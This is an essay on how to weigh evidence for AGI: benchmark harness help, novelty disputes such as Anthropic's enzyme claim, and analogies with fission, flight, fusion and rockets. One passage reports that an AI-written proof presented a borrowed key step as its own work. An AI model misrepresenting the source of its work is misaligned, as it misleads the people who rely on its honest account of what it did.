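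Whether the higher score is inflated or the lower one is unfair depends on what the help contained. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued in July that the official harness made its models look worse than they were. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With both faults corrected, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI put the average human tester's score on those games at 48%.

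This is a good argument, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in it. A person playing the games remembers what she was thinking a move ago. Neither memory feature contains any information about the games, and any developer can switch them on. But Tesla's three-dimensional map held information about the route in the video and would have been useless in another town. A score has to be discounted for task-specific help like that. It doesn't have to be discounted for general help, as long as people credit the result to the model and its harness together.

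ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because identical conditions allow a fair comparison between companies, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It is stricter about a third setup, called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. Astra wrote a maze solver and a program to track moving patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so the foundation treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

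### Old answers and new ones

In 1959 Herbert Gelernter's Geometry Theorem Machine, a program for proving theorems in school geometry, proved that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. The usual school proof begins by drawing an extra line down the middle of the triangle. The program did without that line by comparing the triangle ABC, in which AB equals AC, with its mirror image, ACB. Side AB matches side AC, side AC matches side AB, and the angle at A is common to both, so the two triangles are congruent and the angle at B equals the angle at C.

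The cyberneticist W. R. Ashby, reviewing an anthology of AI research, hailed Gelernter's result as a new proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reported that "a little research" had turned up the same proof, credited to Pappus, who wrote around AD 300. Ashby, not Gelernter, had made the mistaken claim that the proof was new.

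The proof was already 1,600 years old, but this hardly diminishes what the program did, because it had no library of ancient geometry to copy from and found the proof independently. Nobody can assume the same of a language model, which has learned from an enormous body of text. An answer that looks original may be somewhere in that text in other words or another language, and outsiders usually can't search it. A more recent case resembles Ashby's mistake. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes an AI-written proof that improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a box in 1,000 or more dimensions. The estimate was new, but the proof's key step was at least partly borrowed from an argument that a mathematician named Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that the model presented as its own.

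Evidence that a task was not new to a system tends to come late, after someone recognises their own work or writes new questions on which the system scores lower. Unpublished tests, such as ARC Prize's games, are a way to get that evidence early.

### Anthropic's enzyme claim

Novelty and human help are hard to separate in one claim by the AI company Anthropic. On 23 September 2026, the company announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, and people first noticed it as an odd repeating pattern in DNA.

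Anthropic's scientists gave the model five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and told it to look for interesting new ones. About 950 AI agents then worked for 21 hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, the agents found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed that in some viruses that infect bacteria, such a gene sits beside a row of short repeated sequences and a gene for an unknown protein. Nobody yet knows what this system does. The enzyme itself was already known, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic claimed novelty only for features of the wider system, such as the repeats and the extra protein.

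Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and a 2023 patent filing that covers them names him as a co-inventor. His group had identified the repeats and the protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement but had not published. However, they had used Claude throughout and given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he and others in the field had known of Mestre's work for years.

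Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that the company used Mestre's material, and Mestre agrees that he can't prove it did. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it is more plausible that the search involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

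Both sides' statements could all be true, since Mestre's results were unpublished and Anthropic could honestly call the system new to the literature while specialists already knew of it. For judging progress toward AGI, credit matters less than how much of the search the model did without guidance. The best evidence of that would be the exact prompts, which Anthropic's report did not include. A prompt asking for interesting reverse transcriptases would leave nearly all the judgement to the agents, whereas one that mentioned repeats in viral DNA would give them most of the answer. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, who accepts the company's description, sees a real shift in a model's ability to take a broad direction and pick out on its own what is interesting in the data.

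### Who picked the task

Makers usually choose what to show, and they naturally choose what their system does well. An early chess program by Herbert Simon solved brilliant-looking endgames, but only ones in which every move gave check, so it had few moves to consider.

The choice of tests can also change a ranking even when the models stay the same. When Astra launched, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The Next Web noted that this was no better than the OpenAI model Astra replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis then revised the index to include harder tasks and more private ones, and Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on the 7 September version.

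Brooks's first law of artificial intelligence is that observers who see a system perform one task immediately estimate its general competence in related areas, and that the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". Observers can take for granted that a person who passes a law exam has related abilities, and they judge the machine the same way.

Gelernter made this mistake himself. In 1960 he wrote that three years earlier most people had thought his geometry machine would not exist by then. He added that hardly any expert would now dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within another three years. Dreyfus reported in 1965 that the forecast had failed. Machines do now prove theorems that interest mathematicians, but Gelernter's date was decades too early because success with school geometry was little guide to progress in number theory.

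Brooks offers his law as a lesson from experience, not a measurement, and he argues for it forcefully. In the same essay, he says language models "cannot reason at all", which is hard to reconcile with Astra working out the rules of unfamiliar games. His law also applies only to generalizing from one task to many. If outsiders draw 50 tasks at random from everything a job involves and a system completes 45 of them, ordinary sampling theory gives an estimated success rate on the whole job of about 90%, give or take 8 points. This calculation isn't possible if the system's maker picked the tasks.

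### Repetition by outsiders

Independent repetition can catch a failure on any of the earlier checks, because an outsider has no reason to hide failed attempts or supply hints. ARC Prize's results for Astra are stronger evidence than OpenAI's own results for July, because the foundation ran both harnesses itself and had no stake in a high score. Its tests also supported OpenAI's complaint about memory, which until then had rested on OpenAI's word. The foundation still says it is "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and a narrow format.

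AI models pose a problem for repetition that Haber's apparatus did not, because companies update or withdraw them. A year later, even the original team may be unable to run the same system. If so, the only thing left to check is a full record of the prompts and outputs.

In the enzyme case, if Mestre is right that his group found the same system, then two teams have seen it, and the biological finding is better supported than when Anthropic announced it. His account casts doubt on who was first and on how independently Claude worked. Anthropic could test whether Claude drew on leaked material by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first uploaded his drafts, although an older model might fail simply because it is weaker.

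### Success as a lower bound

Someone who believes AGI is near can accept all these criticisms and still argue that one real success proves the task is possible, even if the system had a lot of help or the success was selected from 20 tries and the other 19 failed. That success also sets a lower bound on what the system can do, and the system's best performance may be well above anything its makers have yet seen.

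The reply is correct, with two qualifications. First, luck has to be an unlikely explanation. A system that guesses at random on a question with four options will get it right at least once in 20 tries more than 99% of the time. Second, the lower bound applies to everything that took part in the demonstration. Tesla's video set a lower bound for a car with a map of its route and a driver ready to take over, which is a much weaker result than the same drive by a car alone would have been.

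Failures do not set an upper bound on ability in the same way. Changing two settings soon raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score well above the 7.8% it had in early July 2026, so the low score was not proof that such models can't learn an unfamiliar game. The Next Web adds that, with a harness built by the chip company Nvidia, another model, Claude Opus 5, went from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level.

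But if we counted successes and ignored failures, the evidence could only suggest progress. Failures are informative when people who wanted the system to succeed, and knew how to get the best from it, tried hard and still failed. Developers are best placed to run such trials, but they have little reason to publish the results. ARC Prize's table, which lists the 17.5% alongside the 99.9%, is an exception.

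## Comparing AI with bombs, aircraft and other earlier technologies

A demonstration that passes all these checks still shows only what one system did. To forecast AGI from it, people usually compare AI with an earlier technology. Some argue that because physicists had a crude reactor in 1942 and a bomb in 1945, today's AI systems may be a few years from AGI. Anyone who prefers a later date can point to fusion power, which physicists have pursued since the 1950s but no power station yet supplies. There are so many technologies to choose from that people can easily find one that matches a forecast they already hold.

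### How philosophers judge analogies

In an argument from analogy, two things are alike in some respects and the first has a further feature, so the second plausibly has it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, the economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts in 1921. He called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is whatever we know about the first thing but have not established about the second.

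The positive analogy between the 1942 reactor and a current AI model includes a working system and a large, well-funded effort to build on it. The negative analogy includes the physicists' agreed test of success, which AI researchers lack. We want to find out whether a full-scale device will follow within three years, which is part of the neutral analogy because we don't yet know whether the two cases are alike in this respect.

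We can't judge a comparison between AI and an earlier technology by counting the similarities and subtracting the differences, because a real similarity may be irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody would expect line segments of the same length to do so.

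Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, tried to exclude such cases in 1966. She called similarities between two cases "horizontal" and connections within a single case "vertical". In a good analogy, she argued, the vertical connections are causal, and no essential part of the causal explanation is missing from the second case. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid. On Hesse's view, this comparison became unacceptable when they learned that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow. She also wanted the two cases to share some observable properties, which would rule out many useful analogies in mathematics.

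Paul Bartha's 2010 account of analogy starts with the vertical connections, which link the shared features to the outcome in the original case. Anyone arguing from an analogy has to say exactly what that connection was, then give a reason to think it could also hold in the new case, with no critical difference preventing it. For instance, among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, which might suggest that among boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Under Bartha's account, someone making this argument has to list what the proof about rectangles relies on and check whether any of it fails in three dimensions.

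Comparing AI with fission supports a prediction of fast progress only if the features they share are the ones that made the bomb arrive quickly. The link between the shared features and the predicted one doesn't always have to be a known cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory. He guessed from this strong pattern alone that pointed metal would attract lightning too, and ended with "Let the experiment be made".

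That ending is modest, because an analogy can show that an idea is worth investigating without showing how likely it is. A comparison with fission could be strong enough to justify preparing for early AGI but far too weak to support a claim that AGI is 70% likely by some year.

The philosopher John Norton argues that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that everything depends on facts about the cases at hand. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formula. For a comparison between AI and an earlier technology, four questions bring out most of the facts that matter:

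- Was there a theory that explained why the device should work?
- Was there a quantity that engineers could measure and improve?
- Did they know what value of it they needed?
- What was still missing when the demonstration took place?

### Fission

Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Their reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a heap of graphite bricks and uranium that ran at about half a watt, according to Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015). The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test, followed two years and seven months later, on 16 July 1945.

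Physicists already knew why splitting uranium releases energy. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, which the US government released in 1945, explains that medium-sized nuclei hold together most tightly, so breaking a very heavy nucleus into smaller ones gives off energy. But one split could cause another only if the splitting nucleus emitted spare neutrons, and according to a first-hand recollection recorded by Web of Stories, nobody knew at the end of January 1939 whether it did. Two teams at Columbia University published measurements of these neutrons that April. Fermi later recalled that the exact number mattered because a slightly lower one could have made a chain reaction impossible.

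Fermi needed to raise the reproduction factor, *k*, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The threshold was 1, or slightly more in practice, because a real pile also loses neutrons through its surface. After *n* generations, 100 neutrons become 100 × *k*ⁿ. Fermi's first large test assembly, in September 1941, had a *k* of 0.87, which would reduce 100 neutrons to about 25 after ten generations. An improved version reached 0.918, which would leave about 42. He expected about 1.04 for the Chicago pile, which would increase 100 neutrons to about 148.

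Fermi's team built thirty smaller piles to take measurements before the final one, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). As the final pile rose, Fermi used neutron readings to calculate a number that fell as the pile got closer to a self-sustaining reaction. It was 390 at the 15th layer, 270 at the 25th and 149 at the 36th, and he worked out that the pile would reach that point between the 56th and 57th layers. He could predict the point "almost to the exact brick" days ahead.

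The pile was a forerunner of the reactors that made plutonium for the Trinity bomb, though people often treat it as a small version of the bomb itself. Reactors make plutonium from uranium, and the pile's full-scale descendant was the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. The first reactor there started in September 1944 and was designed for 250 million watts, half a billion times the pile's output. Hank Kosmata explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Chicago Pile-1* that the main difference between it and the pile was cooling. The Hanford reactor soon died down because xenon, which fission produces, was absorbing neutrons. The theory had missed this effect, and the reactor recovered only because the builders had left room for extra fuel. Designing the bomb was a separate problem, and the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima did not need a reactor.

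The government had not waited for the demonstration either. By December 1942 it had acquired land in Tennessee and was negotiating with the chemical company DuPont to build Hanford, which would cost $350 million. Measurements had already indicated that the pile would work, so its success mostly confirmed an existing plan. Heavy spending is a relevant similarity between AI and the wartime bomb project, since the money helped produce the bomb quickly. But much of it went on things that physicists already knew they needed.

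### Flight

The Wright brothers' Flyer made four flights on 17 December 1903, the longest lasting 59 seconds. The time from this prototype to a full-scale device depends on which later aircraft counts as full-scale. In 1914 a scheduled airline began flying passengers one at a time across Tampa Bay in Florida. The Douglas DC-3, which airlines could run at a profit on passengers alone, entered service in 1936, more than 32 years after the Flyer.

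The Wrights had only part of a theory. Nobody could yet calculate the lift of a real wing from its shape, and a practical method came only with the work of the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl at the end of the First World War. What they had was a formula:

lift = *c* × area × speed² × lift coefficient

Lift is in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles per hour. The lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and angle, and *c* is a constant for air, which engineers had long put at 0.005. In 1901 the Wright brothers' glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. They found that a *c* of 0.0033 fitted their measurements better, and they tested some 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel to get reliable lift coefficients.

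For a wing of 500 square feet moving at 30 miles per hour with a lift coefficient of 0.5, the old constant predicts 1,125 pounds of lift and the new one about 743. The Flyer and its pilot weighed about 750 pounds, so a designer who trusted the old constant could have built a machine much too heavy to take off.

The brothers could therefore measure the quantities that mattered, and they knew that lift had to match weight. They calculated that they needed about 8 horsepower and built an engine that gave 12. An airliner had no comparable threshold in physics. It had to be safe, comfortable and cheap enough for people to buy tickets. In 1903, aviation lacked engines that ran for hundreds of hours, instruments for flying in cloud, and airports.

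### Fusion

On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a target containing hydrogen fuel and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. It was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than was delivered to the target, about 1.5 times as much. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy released was only about 1% of the energy the facility used.

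The theory behind fusion is closely related to the theory behind fission, since joining very light nuclei also produces more tightly bound ones, as Smyth explained in the same passage. Researchers need to raise the gain, and simple arithmetic gives a rough target for a power plant. Suppose better lasers turn 10% of their electricity into light, and the plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity. Each unit of electricity the lasers use then returns 0.1 × gain × 0.4 units. The plant needs a gain of 25 just to run its lasers, and a gain of 100 to have three-quarters of its output left to sell. Its lasers would also have to fire several times a second, while the Californian lasers fire about once a day.

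Fusion is much like fission on the questions of theory, quantity and threshold, but it differs in what remains to be done. Physicists turned fusion into a weapon within years, and the hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1952 released fusion energy on an enormous scale. More than seventy years later, they still have not built a fusion power plant, which shows that a goal can take decades to reach even when researchers know how far away it is.

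### Moon rockets

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the basic equation of rocketry in 1903. The speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass. Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the mass ratio must be *e* to the power 11.2/4.4, or about 12.7. A rocket must weigh at least 12.7 times as much at take-off as the part that escapes, even ignoring air resistance and the speed lost to gravity during the climb.

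Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in Massachusetts in March 1926. It rose about 12 metres. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon 43 years later, in July 1969. For most of that time, a Moon landing still needed large engines, guidance, a way to keep a crew alive, and funding. The US government committed to the landing in 1961, and the remaining work took eight years.

### The answers side by side

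| | Fission | Flight | Fusion power | Moon rockets | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Chicago Pile-1, December 1942 | Wright Flyer, December 1903 | Ignition shot, December 2022 | Goddard's rocket, March 1926 | Current general-purpose models |
| Theory | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes | None of general intelligence |
| Quantity to improve | Reproduction factor *k* | Lift, drag and engine power | Energy gain | Exhaust speed and mass ratio | Prediction error and test scores |
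| Known threshold | *k* slightly above 1 | Lift equal to weight, for take-off only | Gain of perhaps 25 to 100 | About 11 km per second | None agreed |
| Still missing | Plutonium, cooling, bomb design | Safety, range, low cost | Efficient lasers, rapid firing, cheap targets | Large engines, guidance, money | Disputed; candidates include long-term memory and learning on the job |
| Full-scale device | Trinity bomb, July 1945 | DC-3 airliner, 1936 | None yet | Apollo 11, July 1969 | AGI |
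| Interval | 2 years 7 months | About 32 years | Unknown | 43 years | Unknown |

Developers of AI know how they train a model, and scaling laws link its prediction error to its size, data and computing power. But nobody knows what level of prediction error would amount to general intelligence, or whether any would. Test scores have the same problem, because people chose what counts as 100% on a definition of AGI. The threshold for a nuclear chain reaction is physical. The reaction sustains itself when *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, reaches 1.

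The table makes the older technologies look a little better than it should, because we fill in their columns with hindsight. In January 1939 nobody had measured *k*, but physicists already knew what they had to measure and what value it had to exceed. By Bartha's standard this is a critical difference from AI for anyone who argues that little work remains, because the measurements and the known threshold let Fermi's colleagues commit to Hanford so early.

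AI has some advantages over earlier technologies. Bosch's team had to build a new steel converter to test an idea, while an AI developer can often test a change in days and copy a finished model at little cost. Rejecting the fission comparison therefore does not show that AGI will take longer than the bomb did.

### Insiders who misjudged the distance

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, used flight and fission to argue that even the people closest to a breakthrough often think it is far away. In 1901, two years before the brothers' first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told Orville that such a flight was fifty years off. In 1939, three years before he ran a chain reaction in uranium, Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain one.

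Yudkowsky argues that the date of a breakthrough depends on the best knowledge in a field, so people with only average knowledge will predict it even less accurately than Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi did. To an expert who does not see how to do something, it feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. Experts also tend to judge difficulty by their present tools, and he thinks that work at the limits of machine learning usually becomes easy within about five years.

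The title of Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks fire alarms work because everyone knows that everyone else has heard them, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects every demonstration before AGI to be more like the smoke, which people can always explain away.

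He gives some demonstrations more weight than others. He thinks people mostly learned from the computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world chess champion that chess was easier than it looked, because Deep Blue's methods were hard to use for anything else. AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go, impressed him more because its methods were more general, but he did not claim to know how many years remained before AGI.

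Yudkowsky also doubts that confident forecasts of a distant AGI come from any model of progress. At a conference where most panelists agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists gave tentative answers, one of which was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them.

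Wright and Fermi may not be typical. Yudkowsky picked them knowing how their stories ended, and such stories would exist even if experts forecast perfectly well. A reader's comment on the essay points out that someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1 should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the last one. Similarly, if a technology has a steady 2% chance of arriving each year, the right forecast is always an average wait of fifty years, yet the chance that it arrives within two years is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. On average, one in 25 of these correct forecasts would look as foolish as Wilbur Wright's.

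Each case is also weaker than it first looks. Wilbur told the story himself in 1908, after he had become famous for proving himself wrong, and the remark dated from the year his glider produced a third of the expected lift. Fermi's 90% comes from a conversation, retold in If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, in which he called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and then put it at 10%. If a person gives ten different things a 10% chance each, about one of them should happen. Yudkowsky believes Fermi also said, a year later, that useful nuclear power would be fifty years off if it was possible at all, but he admits he did not keep the citation.

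Unlike Fermi, his closest colleague, Leo Szilard, who worked with him at Columbia, believed that a nuclear bomb was possible (Byers, 2002, *Fermi and Szilard*). Someone who chose Szilard as the representative insider would conclude that insiders see breakthroughs coming. Yudkowsky would answer that no outsider could have known which of the two to believe.

Choosing cases in which insiders were too optimistic gives the opposite lesson. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Simon and Newell in 1958 and Gelernter in 1960 were also insiders whose predictions were far too optimistic.

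Yudkowsky grants that people who called flight decades away were sometimes right. He claims that experts say such things whether a breakthrough is near or far, so their statements are weak evidence of when it will come. Testing this claim would require forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out. Two anecdotes can't test it, but they are enough to show that a leading researcher's "I don't see how to do it" does not prove that AGI is distant.

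If the argument is right, it also counts against people who conclude from a demonstration that AGI is near, because researchers who don't know how many insights are missing can't know that only a few are. Yudkowsky accepts this, and he expects that we still won't know how many more insights we need after the next breakthrough.

Both of Yudkowsky's examples come from before a crucial measurement. The Wrights' next glider flew much better after their wind-tunnel tests, and by the end of 1942 Fermi could predict which layer of bricks would start the reaction. Yudkowsky says that three months before the pile ran, Fermi no longer thought nuclear energy was distant. In AI, nobody is sure which measurement would improve forecasts that much.

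### Working without a theory

In *Ways to think about AGI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks that people use analogies because they don't know what they are dealing with. If AI were like fission, he writes, we would know what to expect. His preferred comparison is the Apollo programme, whose engineers had theories of gravity and rockets and knew how far away the Moon was. Given the specifications of the Saturn rocket, Isaac Newton could in principle have worked out whether it would get there. Nobody has an equivalent theory of what general intelligence is, why people have more of it than dogs, or why large language models work as well as they do.

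Evans does not infer that AGI is far away. Asking himself whether ever-larger models will get there, he answers "Maybe, yes!"

Evans writes that engineers knew what would happen if they made a rocket 25% bigger, but this overstates how well they understood rockets. The huge F-1 engines of the Saturn V suffered from violent pressure waves that nobody could predict from theory. Engineers fixed the problem by setting off small bombs inside running engines and trying one fuel injector after another. The Wrights also built an aircraft before anyone had a full theory of wings, and BASF found its ammonia catalyst by running thousands of tests. Evans mentions a similar argument from people who say that AI is in an empirical stage and that theory can come later, much as Galileo came before Newton.

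The reply works well against claims that AGI is impossible without a theory, or that builders working by trial and error can't be on the right route. It gives less support to someone who claims to know how much work is left. The Wrights knew what weight they had to lift, and the F-1's engineers knew what thrust they needed, so they could tell when trial and error had succeeded. But Evans says that with AI, we can see the rocket going up but don't know how far away the Moon is.

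Evans also wrote that nobody could plot people and ChatGPT on a chart and draw a line to show when ChatGPT would reach the human level. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores now make such a line possible, but only for those who accept their definition of AGI.

### Wings and rockets

Brooks's 2020 essay *An Analogy For The State Of AI* also compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, and he is sure that present methods will not get there. He likens AI research in the decades after 1956 to flying in balloons, kites and gliders. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, then did for AI what a light and powerful engine did for aviation. He expects the resulting technology to change the world as much as aircraft did. But aircraft never became spacecraft, however much they improved, and getting to the Moon took rockets, which work on different principles.

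If he is right, commercial success is poor evidence that AGI is near. Airlines carried millions of passengers and changed trade, but they did not bring a Moon landing any closer.

Brooks adds that we do not know how hard it will be to reach AGI. If the Earth had the same density but twice the diameter, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and he thinks today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit. The escape speed would also double, which, by Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, would square the required ratio of fueled to empty mass, raising it from 12.7 to about 160. With four times the diameter, the ratio would be about 26,000. Two centuries ago nobody could have said whether Earth was small enough for chemical rockets to carry people into orbit, and Brooks thinks we are in a similar position with intelligence.

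This part of the comparison is persuasive, but it is hard to reconcile with his certainty about wings. An airliner can't fly to the Moon because its wings need air for lift, its engines need oxygen from that air, and the air runs out. Bartha would ask what the equivalent of air is in AI, something that present methods depend on and that runs out before they reach human-level intelligence. Brooks does not identify one. He also says that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them, so the analogy explains his view but adds no evidence for it.

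One reader commented under the essay that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas AI researchers keep finding useful and interesting things on the way to human-level intelligence. The reader preferred a comparison with organic chemistry. Chemists once believed that the substances in living things required a vital force, but they gradually learned to make more and more complex ones. If AI is like organic chemistry, each new ability is a component of the final machine, but if it is like aviation, the abilities can multiply for decades while something essential is still missing. Impressive demonstrations fit either comparison, so choosing between them requires evidence about what the present method still can't do and whether more of the same helps.

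## Judging whether a demonstrated method will extend to general intelligence

Since the 1950s, AI researchers have repeatedly built programs that did a small part of a task and expected more work of the same kind to do the rest. Sometimes they were right, but in other cases they had to give up the method and start again. The early cases are worth studying because we know how they turned out, which we don't yet know for language models.

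### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, complained in his critique of a 1966 AI meeting that when researchers got a computer to do something for the first time, they often regarded the remaining steps as "nothing more than an exercise in technical ability". People now call this mistake the first-step fallacy. Bar-Hillel thought getting from nothing to a poor performance was much easier than getting from there to a good one.

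In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), an updated edition of his 1972 book, Dreyfus quotes this passage and calls it too generous because it describes researchers as being on the right road and only underestimating its length. He argues that nobody is entitled to call something a first step without a reason to believe that more steps of that kind would reach the goal.

The image people now associate with the fallacy, climbing a tree to reach the Moon, is slightly older and seems to have first appeared in print in Dreyfus's December 1965 paper. The editors of an anthology of AI research had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus wrote that by this standard, someone who climbed a tree for the first time could claim to have made progress toward reaching the Moon. The climber is a monkey in a later version, which White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, connects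 with a 2007 paper by Dreyfus.

The joke works because everyone knows that a tree has a top. A climber at the top of a 100-metre tree has covered about a four-millionth of the distance to the Moon and can't go any higher. AI researchers don't know how far their methods can go, so the joke describes a dead end without showing that a particular method is one. On the next page of the 1965 paper, Dreyfus asked the more useful question of whether AI was like a vehicle approaching the speed of light, for which each gain in speed takes more energy than the last, or like the man in the tree, for whom more climbing can't help at all.

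STUDENT, a program Daniel Bobrow wrote at MIT in 1964, solved school algebra problems in simple English by turning the sentences into equations. It used almost no knowledge of what the words meant. It always treated "times" as an instruction to multiply, so it read "the number of times I went to the movies" as "number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". Bobrow acknowledged such limits but called STUDENT a first step toward communicating with computers in ordinary language. Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that it worked only because algebra problems avoid most of the ambiguity that makes English hard for a machine. A larger version of STUDENT would still have depended on that lack of ambiguity.

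### Theorems, chess and translation

In a talk in November 1957, Simon forecast that machines would "in a visible future" handle the full range of human problems. He also made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. A year later, Simon, Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from existing programs to reach the theorem and the music. None of the four predictions had come true by 1967.

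One of those programs was their Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide which steps to try. Dreyfus noted that another program, by the logician Hao Wang, proved all 52 without heuristics in less than five minutes.

The 52 theorems come from propositional logic, which deals with words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". A computer can check any statement in it by trying every combination of true and false, and five basic statements have only 2⁵ = 32 combinations. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can settle every statement in richer systems such as arithmetic. Even a perfect score on the 52 theorems was therefore weak evidence that a program would soon find important new mathematics.

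Chess had a similar history. In 1956 a program at the Los Alamos laboratory beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. Newell, Shaw and Simon then wrote a program for the full board, and in 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice. By 1965 the only improvement Dreyfus could find was that machines could play on the full board, though still poorly.

The difficulty was combinatorial growth, in which the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every sequence of *n* half-moves (one player's turn each) has to consider about 35ⁿ lines of play. In checkers, where the average is about 7 legal moves, it has to consider about 7ⁿ.

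| Half-moves ahead | Lines in checkers | Lines in chess | Time for chess at a million lines a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | 5.8 million | 2.25 trillion | 26 days |
| 12 | 13.8 billion | 3.4 million trillion | about 107,000 years |

A chess program that looks four half-moves ahead can punish a beginner who leaves a piece undefended. Looking eight half-moves ahead takes 1.5 million times as much work, so a program that beats beginners may be far from one that beats masters, even if both use the same method.

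In machine translation, researchers solved the easy problems first. By 1954 Anthony Oettinger at Harvard had produced a mechanical dictionary that translated words one at a time. Over the following decade, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research. Oettinger (1963) wrote that the idea of fully automatic, high-quality translation had "blossomed like a vigorous weed". In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) explained that researchers had thought success was so close because they had quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

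Counting solved problems can make a project look nearly finished when most of the work remains. Suppose a team has solved 90 of 100 problems, spending one month on each, and each of the other ten will take 50 months. The team has solved 90% of the problems but has done only 90 of the 590 months of work, or about 15%.

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to Bar-Hillel's (1960) survey, gives a famous example. In a story about a child looking for his toy box, a reader who sees "The box was in the pen" knows that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that a machine would need something like an encyclopedia of ordinary facts to translate the word correctly, and he thought supplying one was out of the question. Josselson (1971) reported that people in the field generally accepted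 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

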